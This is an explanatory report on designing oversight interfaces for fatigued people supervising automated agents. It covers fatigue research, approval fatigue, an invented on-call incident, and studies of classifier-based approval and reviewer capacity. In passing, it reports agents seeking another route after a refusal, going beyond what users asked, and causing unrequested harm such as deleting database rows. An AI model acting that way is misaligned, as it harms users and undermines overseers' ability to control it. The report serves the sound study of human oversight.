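# Designing oversight interfaces for tired people and poor conditions

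## What a tired overseer of an automated agent has to do

Supervisory control is the human work of starting, monitoring and adjusting a process that otherwise runs automatically. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) compare it to an office where a manager gives general directions, staff turn them into detailed actions, and summaries go back to the manager. Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses "door open" to override the closing doors. Supervisory control also applies to much more complex systems, such as power stations, aircraft and, more recently, software.

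An agent is a system that carries out a task through many actions it chooses itself, such as running commands or moving a vehicle. The overseer is the person responsible for approving, watching, stopping or redirecting it. The oversight interface is everything the overseer uses to learn what the agent is doing and respond to it, from a notification on a locked phone to a wall of control-room panels. Degraded conditions are circumstances that make it harder for the overseer to perceive, think or enter commands, such as too little sleep, noise, a small screen or a slow link.

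No supervisor can be aware of everything in a complex system. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore wanted the system to supply only the information a decision needs, in the most understandable form. They also wanted it to draw attention to failures and to suggest courses of action, or at least show their likely results. This standard is hard to meet even when the supervisor is alert and at a desk.

### Approving, watching, stopping and redirecting

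Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from what happened. Someone called in at night usually joins this cycle after other people have done the planning. The cycle has no separate step for approving single actions, but many software agents add one by pausing during a task to ask for permission.

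To decide whether a proposed action may go ahead, the overseer has to read the command and its target, remember why the agent is doing it, and work out what it will change and whether anyone could reverse it. Tapping to approve takes the same effort whether or not the overseer has thought first, which is a large part of the difficulty. The prompt may also leave out information the overseer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and files, describes prompts that show commands without their effects. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents look for another route after a refusal, so the overseer may soon face the same action in a different form.

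Watching means following the work for signs of trouble, which strains perception and memory even though the overseer is not acting. In a steady industrial plant, too little happens to hold the overseer's attention. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew on laboratory vigilance studies to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when the display hardly changes. Software agents often cause the opposite problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a stream of reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results that arrives faster than people can review it, while the overseer must also remember the agent's plan, its present state and what it has already done. Watching also requires judgement, because not all trouble looks like a violation. Practitioners in *Let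 the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked.

To stop an agent, the overseer must quickly notice the problem, remember where the control is and hit it on the first try. They must also judge what the halt will leave behind. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead. The safe state, in which people can leave the agent without further harm, differs from task to task. The control also has to work. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, class a broken stop button as a pseudo-option, a choice that only seems to give the person influence.

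Redirecting means changing what the agent does without ending the task, for instance by narrowing its scope or prescribing another method. It requires the most judgement, because the overseer has to come up with an alternative rather than just assess one. It usually also takes the most manual effort, because new instructions tend to require typing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists mid-task redirection among the forms of oversight that go beyond yes or no. One of its examples, Amazon Web Services' Bedrock Agents, offers simple confirmation but can also return control to the operator, who changes the parameters or adds context before the action runs.

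Overseers rarely do these jobs one at a time. Mitchell and colleagues note that the person overseeing an AI agent is often also its user, who has their own goal to reach and so has a reason to keep the work moving.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who only watch an automated process tend to lose the picture of its state that they would build up by controlling it by hand. This is the out-of-the-loop problem. In the plants that Bainbridge described, manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over quickly from automatic control has to act on minimum information. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews the consequences. Operators are slower to detect a failure or miss it altogether, and then struggle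 to decide whether and how to intervene. In one crash that the paper recounts, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 concentrated on a red light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending. Trust in the automation and competition for attention both contribute to the problem. In an experiment from the same review, people who had other tasks missed more of an automated system's failures than people who checked the system by hand, and the effect disappeared when supervising the automation was their only task. Operators also lose skills that they don't use. An overseer who has just been woken by a phone is an extreme case, because that person never had a picture of the night's work.

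### Four things that people call fatigue

"Fatigue" covers several conditions with different causes. The International Civil Aviation Organization's definition, which the review *Fatigue in Aviation* quotes, lists sleep loss, extended wakefulness, the phase of the body clock and workload together. It omits habituation, the subject of much of the talk about "approval fatigue". A designer needs to distinguish these causes because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

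Sleep loss is impairment from being awake too long or sleeping too little. *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence* summarises the two-process model of sleep, in which pressure to sleep builds during waking hours and falls during sleep. Sleep loss impairs simple sustained attention most. *The impact of alertness vs. fatigue on interrogators in an actigraphic study* cites extensive evidence that recovery sleep can reverse the effects.

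The early-morning low comes from the other process in that model, the body clock, which promotes sleep at that time. According to *Unravelling the Complexity of Irregular Shiftwork, Fatigue and Sleep Health*, sleep-related road crashes are disproportionately common between 2 and 6 a.m., with another concentration between 2 and 4 p.m. Working hours alone do not explain the pattern, since the meta-analysis *Work schedule characteristics and sleepiness* found that sleepiness rises during night shifts, up to about the seventh hour, but not during day shifts. Sleeping beforehand helps by removing sleep pressure that would add to the low, but it does not shift the body clock. An organisation can also postpone the decision until morning or give it to a colleague for whom it is already daytime.

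Someone who slept well and started at nine can still decline during a long watch. *Fatigue in Aviation* attributes this kind of mental fatigue mainly to time on task and cognitive workload, and sleepiness mainly to sleep loss, time awake and disruption of the body clock. The two interact. Asking people how sleepy they feel may miss the strain of sustained work. The natural remedy is rest from the task, even without sleep. Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that split a long-running job among several people.

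Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. It is a form of learning, and it happens in rested people too. Changing the signal can help distinguish it from sleepiness, because a habituated person still reacts to something unfamiliar, while a sleepy person may be slow to react to anything. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people through a five-day working week. Attention to repeated security warnings recovered partly from one day to the next, but not enough to make up for the overall decline. Habituation theory accounts for this recovery by the break in the warnings, so it would be a mistake to credit it to sleep. The recovery may not last, because habituation sets in faster with each new series of signals, according to *Characteristics of Habituation*, a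 Florida State University course handout based on a 1966 paper by Richard Thompson and William Spencer.

Approval fatigue means approving requests without reading them after many similar requests. It is mostly habituation, though participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* also clicked through prompts because they were in a hurry. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports a similar drift among code reviewers, who approve more of the agents' work and comment less as they gain experience. Sleep, breaks and shorter shifts alone will not fix most of this. Showing fewer prompts helps, as does making them look different when the requests are different.

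### Poor surroundings

Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight reduces risk only if the overseer has the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They count staying attentive as part of self-control, and give the example of a fleet of autonomous vehicles so uneventful to oversee that a normal person's mind wanders. Tiredness directly weakens self-control, while poor surroundings can reduce the knowledge and power of even an overseer who is wide awake.

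A small screen cuts off long commands and file paths, sometimes hiding the part that shows what the agent will delete. Noise drowns out alarms. In the dark, a bright display dazzles and physical controls are hard to find. Over a slow link, the overseer sees an old state of the work, and the command to stop arrives late. Gloves make small touch targets unreliable, and some touchscreens do not register gloved fingers at all. After an interruption, the overseer has to reconstruct what the agent was doing and which checks were already complete. Time pressure shortens the checking, and some practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* admitted to skipping review when short of time.

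### An engineer, a phone and 240 servers

The following case and its figures are invented to make the design choices concrete. An online shop runs on 240 servers, of which 200 serve web pages, 12 hold databases and the rest do background work. An agent maintains them overnight. When busy and uninterrupted, it takes an action every three seconds, and it takes about 900 in an ordinary night. The present rules escalate 60 of those, which means that a person decides whether to allow them instead of the system allowing or blocking them automatically. The engineer should refuse about one in 300 escalated requests, or one every five nights.

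The engineer is on her third night on call. She got up at 07:00, worked a full day and went to sleep at midnight. At 03:00 her phone rings and wakes her. The room is dark, and she has only the phone to work with because her laptop is at the office. Over the mobile connection, a command takes six seconds to reach the agent, which can complete two more actions in that time. The connection also drops for up to thirty seconds at a time.

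| What the agent can do | Whether the company can undo it |
|---|---|
| Restart a service | Yes, in 1 minute |
| Move traffic between web servers | Yes, in 2 minutes |
| Change a server's settings | Yes, in 5 minutes, from a saved copy |
| Delete a web server | Yes, in 40 minutes; it holds no customer data |
| Delete a database | Partly: restoring the midnight backup takes 4 hours, and later orders are lost |
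| Delete backups | No |

Deleting a database or its backups is a destructive action, meaning one that is very hard or impossible to undo. The shop takes 400 orders an hour at night, so if it lost a database at 03:00, it would lose 1,200 orders (three hours' worth) even if the restore succeeded.

The call concerns the main database server. Its disk is 92 per cent full and filling by one percentage point every five minutes, so it will be full at 03:40, when the shop will stop taking orders. The agent asks for permission to delete a folder that it describes as old backups. The folder also contains the only copy of last midnight's backup, but the prompt shows only the folder's path. Meanwhile, the agent is partway through updating the software on the 200 web servers. It has finished 90 and has the next ten out of service; the other 190 can carry the night's traffic.

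A second engineer is on call but asleep at home, and he can be at a laptop fifteen minutes after the phone wakes him. The company's database specialist starts work at 07:00 and does not answer calls before then.

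## What sleep loss, long watches and poor surroundings do to judgement

Nobody can test a requirement that an interface be "usable when tired", because it doesn't specify how tired the person is or what they still have to do. A testable requirement specifies the hours of sleep and of wakefulness, the minutes since waking, the time of day, the length of the watch, the device, the light, the quality of the link and the time left to decide. For the engineer at the online shop, it would read: three hours of sleep after 17 hours awake, third night on call, just woken, 03:00, a phone in a dark room, a link with a six-second delay and gaps of up to thirty seconds, and forty minutes until the disk is full.

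The designer needs to know how much each condition weakens each ability. Research shows that some abilities hold up surprisingly well after a night without sleep, while others fail even though the person's main work still looks normal. These findings don't support the common view that tiredness lowers every ability at once.

### Checking an automated aid after twenty hours awake

A Berlin experiment published in 2011 found that sleepy overseers did not simply accept whatever the machine proposed. Thirty-two engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system that kept oxygen, pressure and other values in range until something broke. An alarm then came on, and the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. The repair took a minute, during which the student controlled the affected part by hand.

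Half the students had an aid that only named the fault. The other half had one that also carried out every step of the response once the student confirmed. Every student worked a day session from 10:00 to 14:00 and a night session from 04:00 to 08:00, after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students did the night session first. Each session had five blocks of 40 minutes, and the aid was available only in the middle three. The experimenters warned everyone that the aid was reliable but not perfect. To check a diagnosis, the students had to click on a gauge or graph, which then stayed visible for ten seconds, so the experimenters knew what each student had looked at.

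The students spent longer on their checks at night than by day (22.7 seconds against 19.6) and opened more of the readings that a full check required (97 per cent against 92). Late in the second session, the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students who saw it by day followed it, compared with only one of the 16 who saw it at night. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation without checking it enough, and in this experiment mainly the rested students showed it. The seven who followed the wrong diagnosis by day had opened 61.5 per cent of the necessary readings for that fault, while the other nine had opened all of them.

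The gap is wide, but it rests on only eight students' mistakes. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would divide eight errors at least this unevenly between two groups of 16 about 4 per cent of the time. If one more student had followed the wrong diagnosis at night, the figure would have been 11 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, running from 20 to 70 per cent for the day group and from almost zero to 30 per cent for the night group. Each student also met a wrong diagnosis only once, after four hours of training and a qualifying test. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that sleepiness leads to blind acceptance, but it does not show that a particular engineer will check carefully at 03:00, and it would be reckless to use it to justify having tired overseers.

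A later experiment separated the effect of the early-morning low from that of lost sleep. In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues had 49 people use the same simulator at either 05:00 or 17:00, without keeping them up beforehand. The early group again checked the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often. When the aid first gave wrong advice, only the early group took more diagnostic steps than they had with correct advice. But this extra care did not measurably improve their diagnoses. On average, only 17 per cent of the repairs ordered at that point were correct, with no significant difference between the groups. Checking may have helped so little because participants had trained on the simulator for well under an hour and did not know what the readings ought to be.

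### Protected tasks and neglected tasks

Hockey's compensatory control model, a psychological account of how people work under strain, explains how someone can be both sleepy and careful. People compare their performance with their goals. When noise or sleep loss makes them fall short, they can put in more effort or settle for less. Usually they put the extra effort into the goal that matters most and settle for less on the others. They answer minor requests late, switch to simpler methods and narrow their attention. Anyone who measures only the main task will therefore see little wrong.

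Much of the Berlin experiment fits this account. With the aid on, the students identified more than 98 per cent of faults correctly, by day and by night. But they rated the night work as more effortful and did worse on a side task, which was to click an icon that appeared roughly twice a minute, confirming a communication link. By day they clicked faster with the aid than without it, but at night they slowed down as the session went on, even with the aid. They showed no such loss at night on another side task, noting the carbon dioxide level every minute, so the experiment only partly supports the model.

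Students with the more automated aid found faults as quickly at night as by day, whereas those with the simpler aid were slower at night at first. In the last block, everyone went back to working by hand, without an aid. Students who had used the more automated aid then had considerably more trouble at night than by day, and the others did not. This is the out-of-the-loop problem, made worse by sleep loss. The automation that best protects a tired person's routine work may leave that person least able to take over.

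In a separate task, Clegg and colleagues gave 47 people four jobs at once: tracking a target, managing fuel, answering radio messages and watching for changes in lights and gauges. At 05:00 their tracking and radio work were no worse than at 17:00, but their detection of a red warning light fell from 85 to 64 per cent. The drop appeared only when the tracking was difficult, and people generally rated monitoring as the least important of the four jobs.

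Hockey's model is less helpful for predicting whether a tired person will check an aid. In earlier work by his group, sleep-deprived operators sampled less information, whereas the Berlin students sampled more. Both results fit the model, since one person may treat checking as part of the main task and another may skip it to save effort. A designer therefore has to work out what the overseer will treat as the main task. At the shop, the alert is about the disk, so the engineer will put her effort there. She may well forget the ten web servers that the agent has taken out of service for an update, because they are a side task.

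### Steady accuracy, weaker self-knowledge

Naval personnel often search sonar images for dangerous objects after a long day on the water. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested people trained for this work and analysed the results of 36 who stayed awake for more than 24 hours. The participants searched at 07:00, 18:00, 00:30 and 07:00 the next morning. In one of the two daytime sessions, they worked without software assistance. In the other three, software drew a dashed circle around possible targets, and they had to accept or reject each circle. The software missed some targets and circled some harmless objects. The navy keeps the rates of these errors secret, but they did not change between sessions.

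With the software's cues, the participants found 79 per cent of the main targets in the daytime session, 80.5 per cent after midnight and 78.3 per cent the next morning. They also got faster, taking 103 minutes in the daytime session and 73 the next morning. Smith and colleagues think that expertise and practice are a more likely explanation than the software. Nobody did the search without cues at night, the cues had made no difference by day, and earlier work by the same group had found that performance also held up without them.

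The participants' judgement of their own work did get worse. They rated their confidence in each detection from 1 to 5. Their confidence stayed near 3.6 for correct detections but rose from 2.1 to 2.5 for false alarms. The researchers scored how well confidence matched correctness, where 0.5 means that confidence carries no information and 1 means that it separates right from wrong perfectly. The score fell from 0.75 to 0.70, a modest change supported by moderate statistical evidence. The change matters in naval work because commanders use these ratings to decide what to send to investigate an object.

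Trust in the software also fell, from 3.4 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale, yet people accepted and rejected its cues at much the same rates as before. The sessions in which people were most tired always came last, so the software's repeated false alarms may also have lowered trust. Either way, what tired people said about the software was a poor guide to how they used it. This suggests that designers of approval prompts should rely little on how sure a tired overseer claims to be.

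### Following a rule and changing a plan

Laboratory studies of sleep loss long relied mainly on simple, dull tests. *The Impact of Sleep Deprivation on Decision Making* (Harrison and Horne, 2000) reviewed the evidence on harder tasks. It found that people who have missed a night's sleep still do well on tasks with clear rules and a single answer, such as logical reasoning and intelligence tests, provided that the task interests them. They do worse when they have to handle the unexpected, ignore distractions, think of something new or drop a plan that has stopped working.

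In one of Harrison and Horne's own experiments, participants who had been awake for 36 hours played a business game in which they had to sell a product in an increasingly crowded market. They could still understand and reason about long written material, and they did no worse on a separate reasoning test. In the game, however, they kept returning to decisions that had worked earlier and ended up insolvent or close to it, while rested players were still doing well. Harrison and Horne also cite a simulated military operation in which soldiers, after about 36 hours, lost track of critical tasks and stopped updating their maps. Another researcher's work, described in the review, found that sleep-deprived people were more open to leading remarks. This is a concern wherever overseers read an agent's own reasons for an action it proposes.

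A Washington State University experiment, described in Ferguson's news release *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, isolated the failure to learn from results. The 26 adults who took part saw a series of numbers and had less than a second to decide whether to respond to each. They earned a pretend reward for responding to some numbers and for holding back on others, and had to discover which were which. Then the researchers swapped the two sets without warning. Rested participants adjusted within 8 to 16 numbers. The 13 who had gone without sleep, for up to 62 hours, had almost no success even after 40 numbers.

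Sixty-two hours without sleep is far longer than an ordinary night on call, and an engineer normally has more than a second to respond. The result is still relevant to redirecting an agent, where the overseer has to notice that a sensible earlier instruction now produces bad results. It also helps explain why the Berlin students succeeded. They could expose the wrong diagnosis by following a rule, comparing it with readings they already knew how to interpret, whereas the sleepless participants in Washington had to discover that the rule had changed.

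The evidence on how sleep loss affects risk-taking is less settled. Some studies have found that it makes people more cautious, and the Berlin researchers gave this as one explanation for the extra checking. But in a card game that Harrison and Horne describe, sleep-deprived players kept choosing packs with high rewards and ruinous penalties after rested players had learned to avoid them. A designer can't count on either tendency, so where possible it is better to replace an open judgement with a check that has a definite answer. For example, an engineer could be asked "Does this folder contain the only copy of last midnight's backup?" instead of "Is it wise to delete these old backups?", which requires imagining what might go wrong.

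### The first minutes after waking

None of these experiments tested people in the position of the engineer, who was asleep when the phone rang. Their participants had stayed awake all night or had at least had time to get to a laboratory after waking.

Sleep inertia is the slowness and confusion that follow waking. It is worst in the first minutes and usually fades within an hour, but too little sleep or waking during the early-morning low can prolong it. Naps therefore help less than their length suggests if the person has to make a decision immediately afterwards. SAFTE, the fatigue model that Smith and colleagues used, treats sleep inertia separately from hours awake, sleep debt and the body clock. Requirements should also address it separately, because limiting working hours does not prevent it.

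At the shop, the design therefore has to account for when the engineer makes each decision. The disk will be full at 03:40, so the whole incident falls within forty minutes of her waking, but she will probably think more clearly at 03:25 than at 03:02. Any safe way to make the disk fill more slowly also gives her judgement time to recover. Calling the second engineer helps less than it seems to, because he too will have just woken up.

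Safety campaigns often equate 17 hours awake with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 per cent, and 24 hours with 0.10 per cent. The comparison comes from matching people's scores on laboratory tests, largely of speed and coordination. It gives managers a vivid reason to limit hours, but it is a poor measure of how sleep loss affects an approval decision. Harrison and Horne found that sleep loss affects following rules and revising plans differently, which a single alcohol figure cannot show. There is also no alcohol equivalent for the engineer's short sleep and sudden waking after 17 hours awake.

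### What happens during a long watch

Bainbridge's limit of about half an hour for watching a display that hardly changes applies to rested people too. Newer experiments add some detail on what declines during a watch and how soon the decline begins.

Having less to do can make people sleepier within minutes. In *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) gave 23 drivers three 17-minute rides on a test track in Stuttgart. The drivers drove by hand in one ride, constantly supervised a self-driving car in another, and in another rode in a self-driving car that they knew would warn them before they had to take over. They rated themselves 0.8 of a point sleepier after the ride with warnings than after manual driving, on the standard nine-point Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, and their brain activity changed in the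 same direction. The ride with constant supervision did not differ significantly from manual driving. The drivers had never used an automated car before, so their reactions might change with experience, but an on-call overseer of an agent usually works as they did when they became sleepiest, relying on a warning to know when to step in.

People respond more slowly the longer they have waited since the last decision. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) found this in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, in which 12 people supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether each change it made was correct. The changes came between 8 and 92 seconds apart. About 90 per cent of the judgements were right, and accuracy showed no credible decline over the session. The 90 per cent figure excludes trials in which people gave no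 answer, about a tenth of the total, and missed changes are what a designer fears during a long watch. The participants also had a break halfway through.

Checking can decline in rested people as well. In the Berlin experiment, the seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis by day had been checking less and less while the aid was right. At night the amount of checking stayed high. The effect of time therefore depends on what the person has learned from the aid and cannot be predicted from hours on duty alone. Repeated approval prompts cause a similar decline through habituation.

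### Screens, links, vibration and gloves

The effects of poor surroundings are often simple enough to calculate before anyone runs a test.

A small screen can make two different requests look the same. Suppose a phone shows only the first 35 characters of a file path, and the paths of a disposable folder and an essential one have the same first 39 characters. Even an alert engineer cannot tell them apart without scrolling. The designer can search the company's real paths for such pairs and count them.

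A slow link can delay both the engineer's commands and the picture she sees. At the shop, the agent completes two actions while a command travels. If the picture on the phone is also six seconds old, the agent completes four actions between an event and the arrival of the engineer's response, even if she reacts instantly. If the link drops for thirty seconds, the agent completes ten more. People who control distant equipment over a slow link tend to make one small move and wait for the result. People who see no result may press the button again, so a second press must be harmless.

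How often people miss a button depends on its size relative to the spread of their touches around its centre. Fitts's law, the standard model of aimed movement, gives the time to hit a target as *T* = *a* + *b* log₂(2*D*/*W*), where *D* is the distance to the target, *W* is its width, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the person and the device. Halving the width adds as much time as doubling the distance. Someone who rushes instead of taking that extra time will miss more often.

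Vibration and gloves make touches scatter more widely. Suppose that bare-handed touches on a steady phone are normally distributed from left to right around the centre of a button, with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres. About 5 per cent will miss a button 8 millimetres wide. If thick gloves or a moving vehicle raise the standard deviation to 3 millimetres, 18 per cent will miss, and the button has to be 12 millimetres wide to bring the misses back to 5 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, so a design team should measure the scatter with the actual gloves, in the actual vehicle, before setting the button size. A miss is also far more serious if "approve" is next to "refuse" than if there is empty space around both.

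### Measuring whether someone is fit to oversee

If a device could tell when a person was too tired to decide, the interface could pass the decision to somebody else. The best-known test of tiredness is the Psychomotor Vigilance Task, which usually lasts ten minutes. A signal appears at irregular intervals, and the person presses a button as quickly as possible each time. Sleepy people respond more slowly on average and sometimes fail to respond for a noticeable moment.

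The test is sensitive because it is dull. Harrison and Horne point out that rewards or knowledge of results can restore a sleepy person's performance on monotonous tests, so a sleepy person who badly wants to pass may do so. The test also measures attention rather than judgement. The Berlin students averaged 309 milliseconds at night and 293 by day, yet they checked the aid more thoroughly at night. Nobody could sensibly infer from that 16-millisecond difference whether one of them would accept a wrong diagnosis. The test would also take the engineer ten minutes, a quarter of the time she has, and the disk would meanwhile fill by another two percentage points.

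Fatigue models don't require a test at the moment of decision. In the naval study, participants wore wristbands that recorded their movement, and the SAFTE model turned their sleep and waking hours into an alertness score out of 100. Scores below 70 count as impaired. The average score was 69 before the session after midnight and 58 before the next morning's session, although participants found as many targets as ever. A manager who used the score to decide who could work would have sent home people who could still detect targets but had become less aware of their own mistakes. The score is better suited to planning rotas than to screening single decisions.

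Eye-tracking cameras are attractive because the overseer doesn't have to do anything. Ficarella and colleagues found that people moved their eyes less and held each gaze for longer after longer waits, and blinked more often and for longer as they spent more time on the task. These differences may help researchers distinguish disengagement from falling vigilance. But eye tracking is a long way from practical use as a warning device. A computer model using eye data from the preceding seconds predicted whether a response would be slow or fast with at most 56 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

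Sensors on the body are also harder to use in real workplaces. In *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026) studied 14 professional drivers in a simulator and six others on a real track. The drivers completed a short drive, an hour of demanding memory exercises and another short drive. They felt sleepier afterwards, but no measure showed a statistically significant difference between the two drives. Heart-rate variability rose and breathing slowed, as the researchers had expected of tired people. Blink length, brain activity and skin conductance did not change as predicted. On the real train, vibration broke sensor connections, and usable blink data came from only three of the six drivers.

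Bosch and colleagues consider heart-rate variability and breathing the most promising measures for further work. That is a reasonable research plan, but the evidence is thin. No comparison group spent the hour resting, so the changes might only reflect drivers settling into their seats. The dead man's handle, which a driver must keep operating to prove that he is conscious, was no better a measure. In the simulator, drivers missed about as many of its reminders before the memory exercises as after them. People can keep up such a practised movement while their attention is elsewhere, and the same would be true of a button that an overseer presses to confirm being awake.

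None of these instruments can currently be used to certify that a person is fit to make a particular decision. An organisation can use sleep records to plan shifts and offer a test to people who doubt their own fitness, but interface designers have to assume that the overseer may be impaired without anyone knowing it. The requirements below apply this assumption to the shop.

| Impaired function | Requirement |
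|---|---|
| Keeping side tasks in mind | The ten web servers return to service, or raise their own alert, without the engineer having to remember them. |
| Taking over after relying on automation | The agent can reach a safe state by itself if the engineer is not ready to work by hand. |
| Knowing when one is wrong | No permission depends only on how sure the engineer says she is. |
| Dropping a plan that has stopped working | A change that undermines an earlier decision brings that decision back to her, with the change stated. |
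| Thinking of alternatives | She can choose a workable course without having to invent one. |
| Thinking clearly just after waking | A reversible measure is available that postpones any irreversible decision. |
| Noticing rare changes during a long watch | Safety never depends on her spotting a change that raises no alert. |
| Reading details on a phone | The part of a command or path that sets it apart from similar ones is visible without scrolling. |
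| Acting on current information over a slow link | Each view shows its age, a repeated press does no harm, and the agent starts no destructive action while the link is down. |
| Hitting the intended control | Button sizes follow from the spread of touches that testers measure in the worst expected conditions. |

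## Deciding which actions reach the person

An overseer can give careful attention to only a limited number of requests in a night. Each request, even one with an obvious answer, leaves less attention for the others, so it helps to ask whether each kind of action is worth the overseer's attention. At the online shop, the engineer gets 60 requests a night under the present rules, and the right answer to 299 out of every 300 is yes.

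### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask most users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many of them. In this mode, a separate AI model called a classifier makes most of the approval decisions by judging whether each action is safe enough to run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes an experiment that compared the classifier with people.

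Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they answered permission prompts. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

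The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937, or 89.0 per cent, including 800 that testers approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, 137 commands were caught by both and 110 got past both.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
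| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring commands to get past both the classifier and the person would have stopped 943 dangerous ones, or 89.6 per cent. The person adds 0.6 of a percentage point, and has to answer every prompt to do so. The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier missed. If they had spotted these as often as they spotted dangerous commands in general, they would have caught about 16. A shortfall that large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times. A second check is most useful when it fails on different cases from the first, but the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too.

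Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This decline explains only part of the low overall score, because even fresh testers approved about five out of every six dangerous commands. Breaks and shorter sessions could at best have kept the testers' block rate at about 17 per cent.

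Anthropic sells the product that did better in the experiment, so an independent repetition would be valuable. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. People who reach a fiftieth prompt may also click faster than those who don't, or be at a duller stage of the task, so the decline can't be attributed to habituation alone. The detection rates don't show how well the classifier worked overall, because one that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent, and Anthropic gives no figure for harmless commands refused during the experiment.

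An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, helps to fill that gap. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff. But it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. These cases are closer to what an on-call engineer faces than an obviously dangerous command in a test.

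### What approval rates can and cannot tell

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That alone doesn't prove they are careless, because the engineer at the shop would approve 99.7 per cent if she judged every request perfectly.

The contrast with plans is more informative. Users reject 39 per cent of the work plans Claude Code presents. Many of those rejections must be about taste or method rather than danger, so 39 per cent isn't a detection rate. It does show that the same people will object when the timing and form of a request engage them. A plan usually concerns what the user wants to achieve, while a permission prompt concerns one step towards it.

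Many users also avoid the prompts altogether, so asking about everything often leads to no check at all. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had either switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Evidence from real sessions also favours the classifier, though it is less conclusive. In May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a working database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

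### Why asking about everything can catch less

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose reliability falls as requests accumulate. The chance of catching a dangerous request is

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)),

where ℓ is the number of requests that the person has received so far and *C* is the person's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request. Each further request lowers reliability by two percentage points, until it settles at 0.2 from the 65th request onwards. The 44th request is 19 over capacity, so reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 19 = 0.62.

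Turan applied the model to 125 actions of coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge. An automated guard gave each action a risk score and escalated those above a threshold. If the threshold is too high, dangerous actions run without review, and if it is too low, the reviewer gets so many requests that dangerous ones slip through at the end of the queue. At every reviewer capacity Turan tried, the best threshold meant escalating well short of all the actions.

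| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking about one more action can reduce the number of dangerous actions caught, because it moves every later request one place further down the queue. If a request has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous and arrives when reliability is 0.7, asking about it catches 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 of a dangerous action on average. But if just one dangerous request is still to come while reliability is falling, the extra question lowers the chance of catching it by 0.02, almost three times the gain. Because the guard sorts actions by risk, the last ones it would add are the least likely to be worth asking about.

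These results depend on the reliability curve, which Turan assumed and did not fit to real people. If reliability never fell, escalating everything would catch the largest number of dangerous actions. Which actions count as dangerous is also uncertain. Turan labelled them himself, and when three AI-simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk labelled them again, they agreed only moderately. The most relaxed reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the most cautious called 45 safe.

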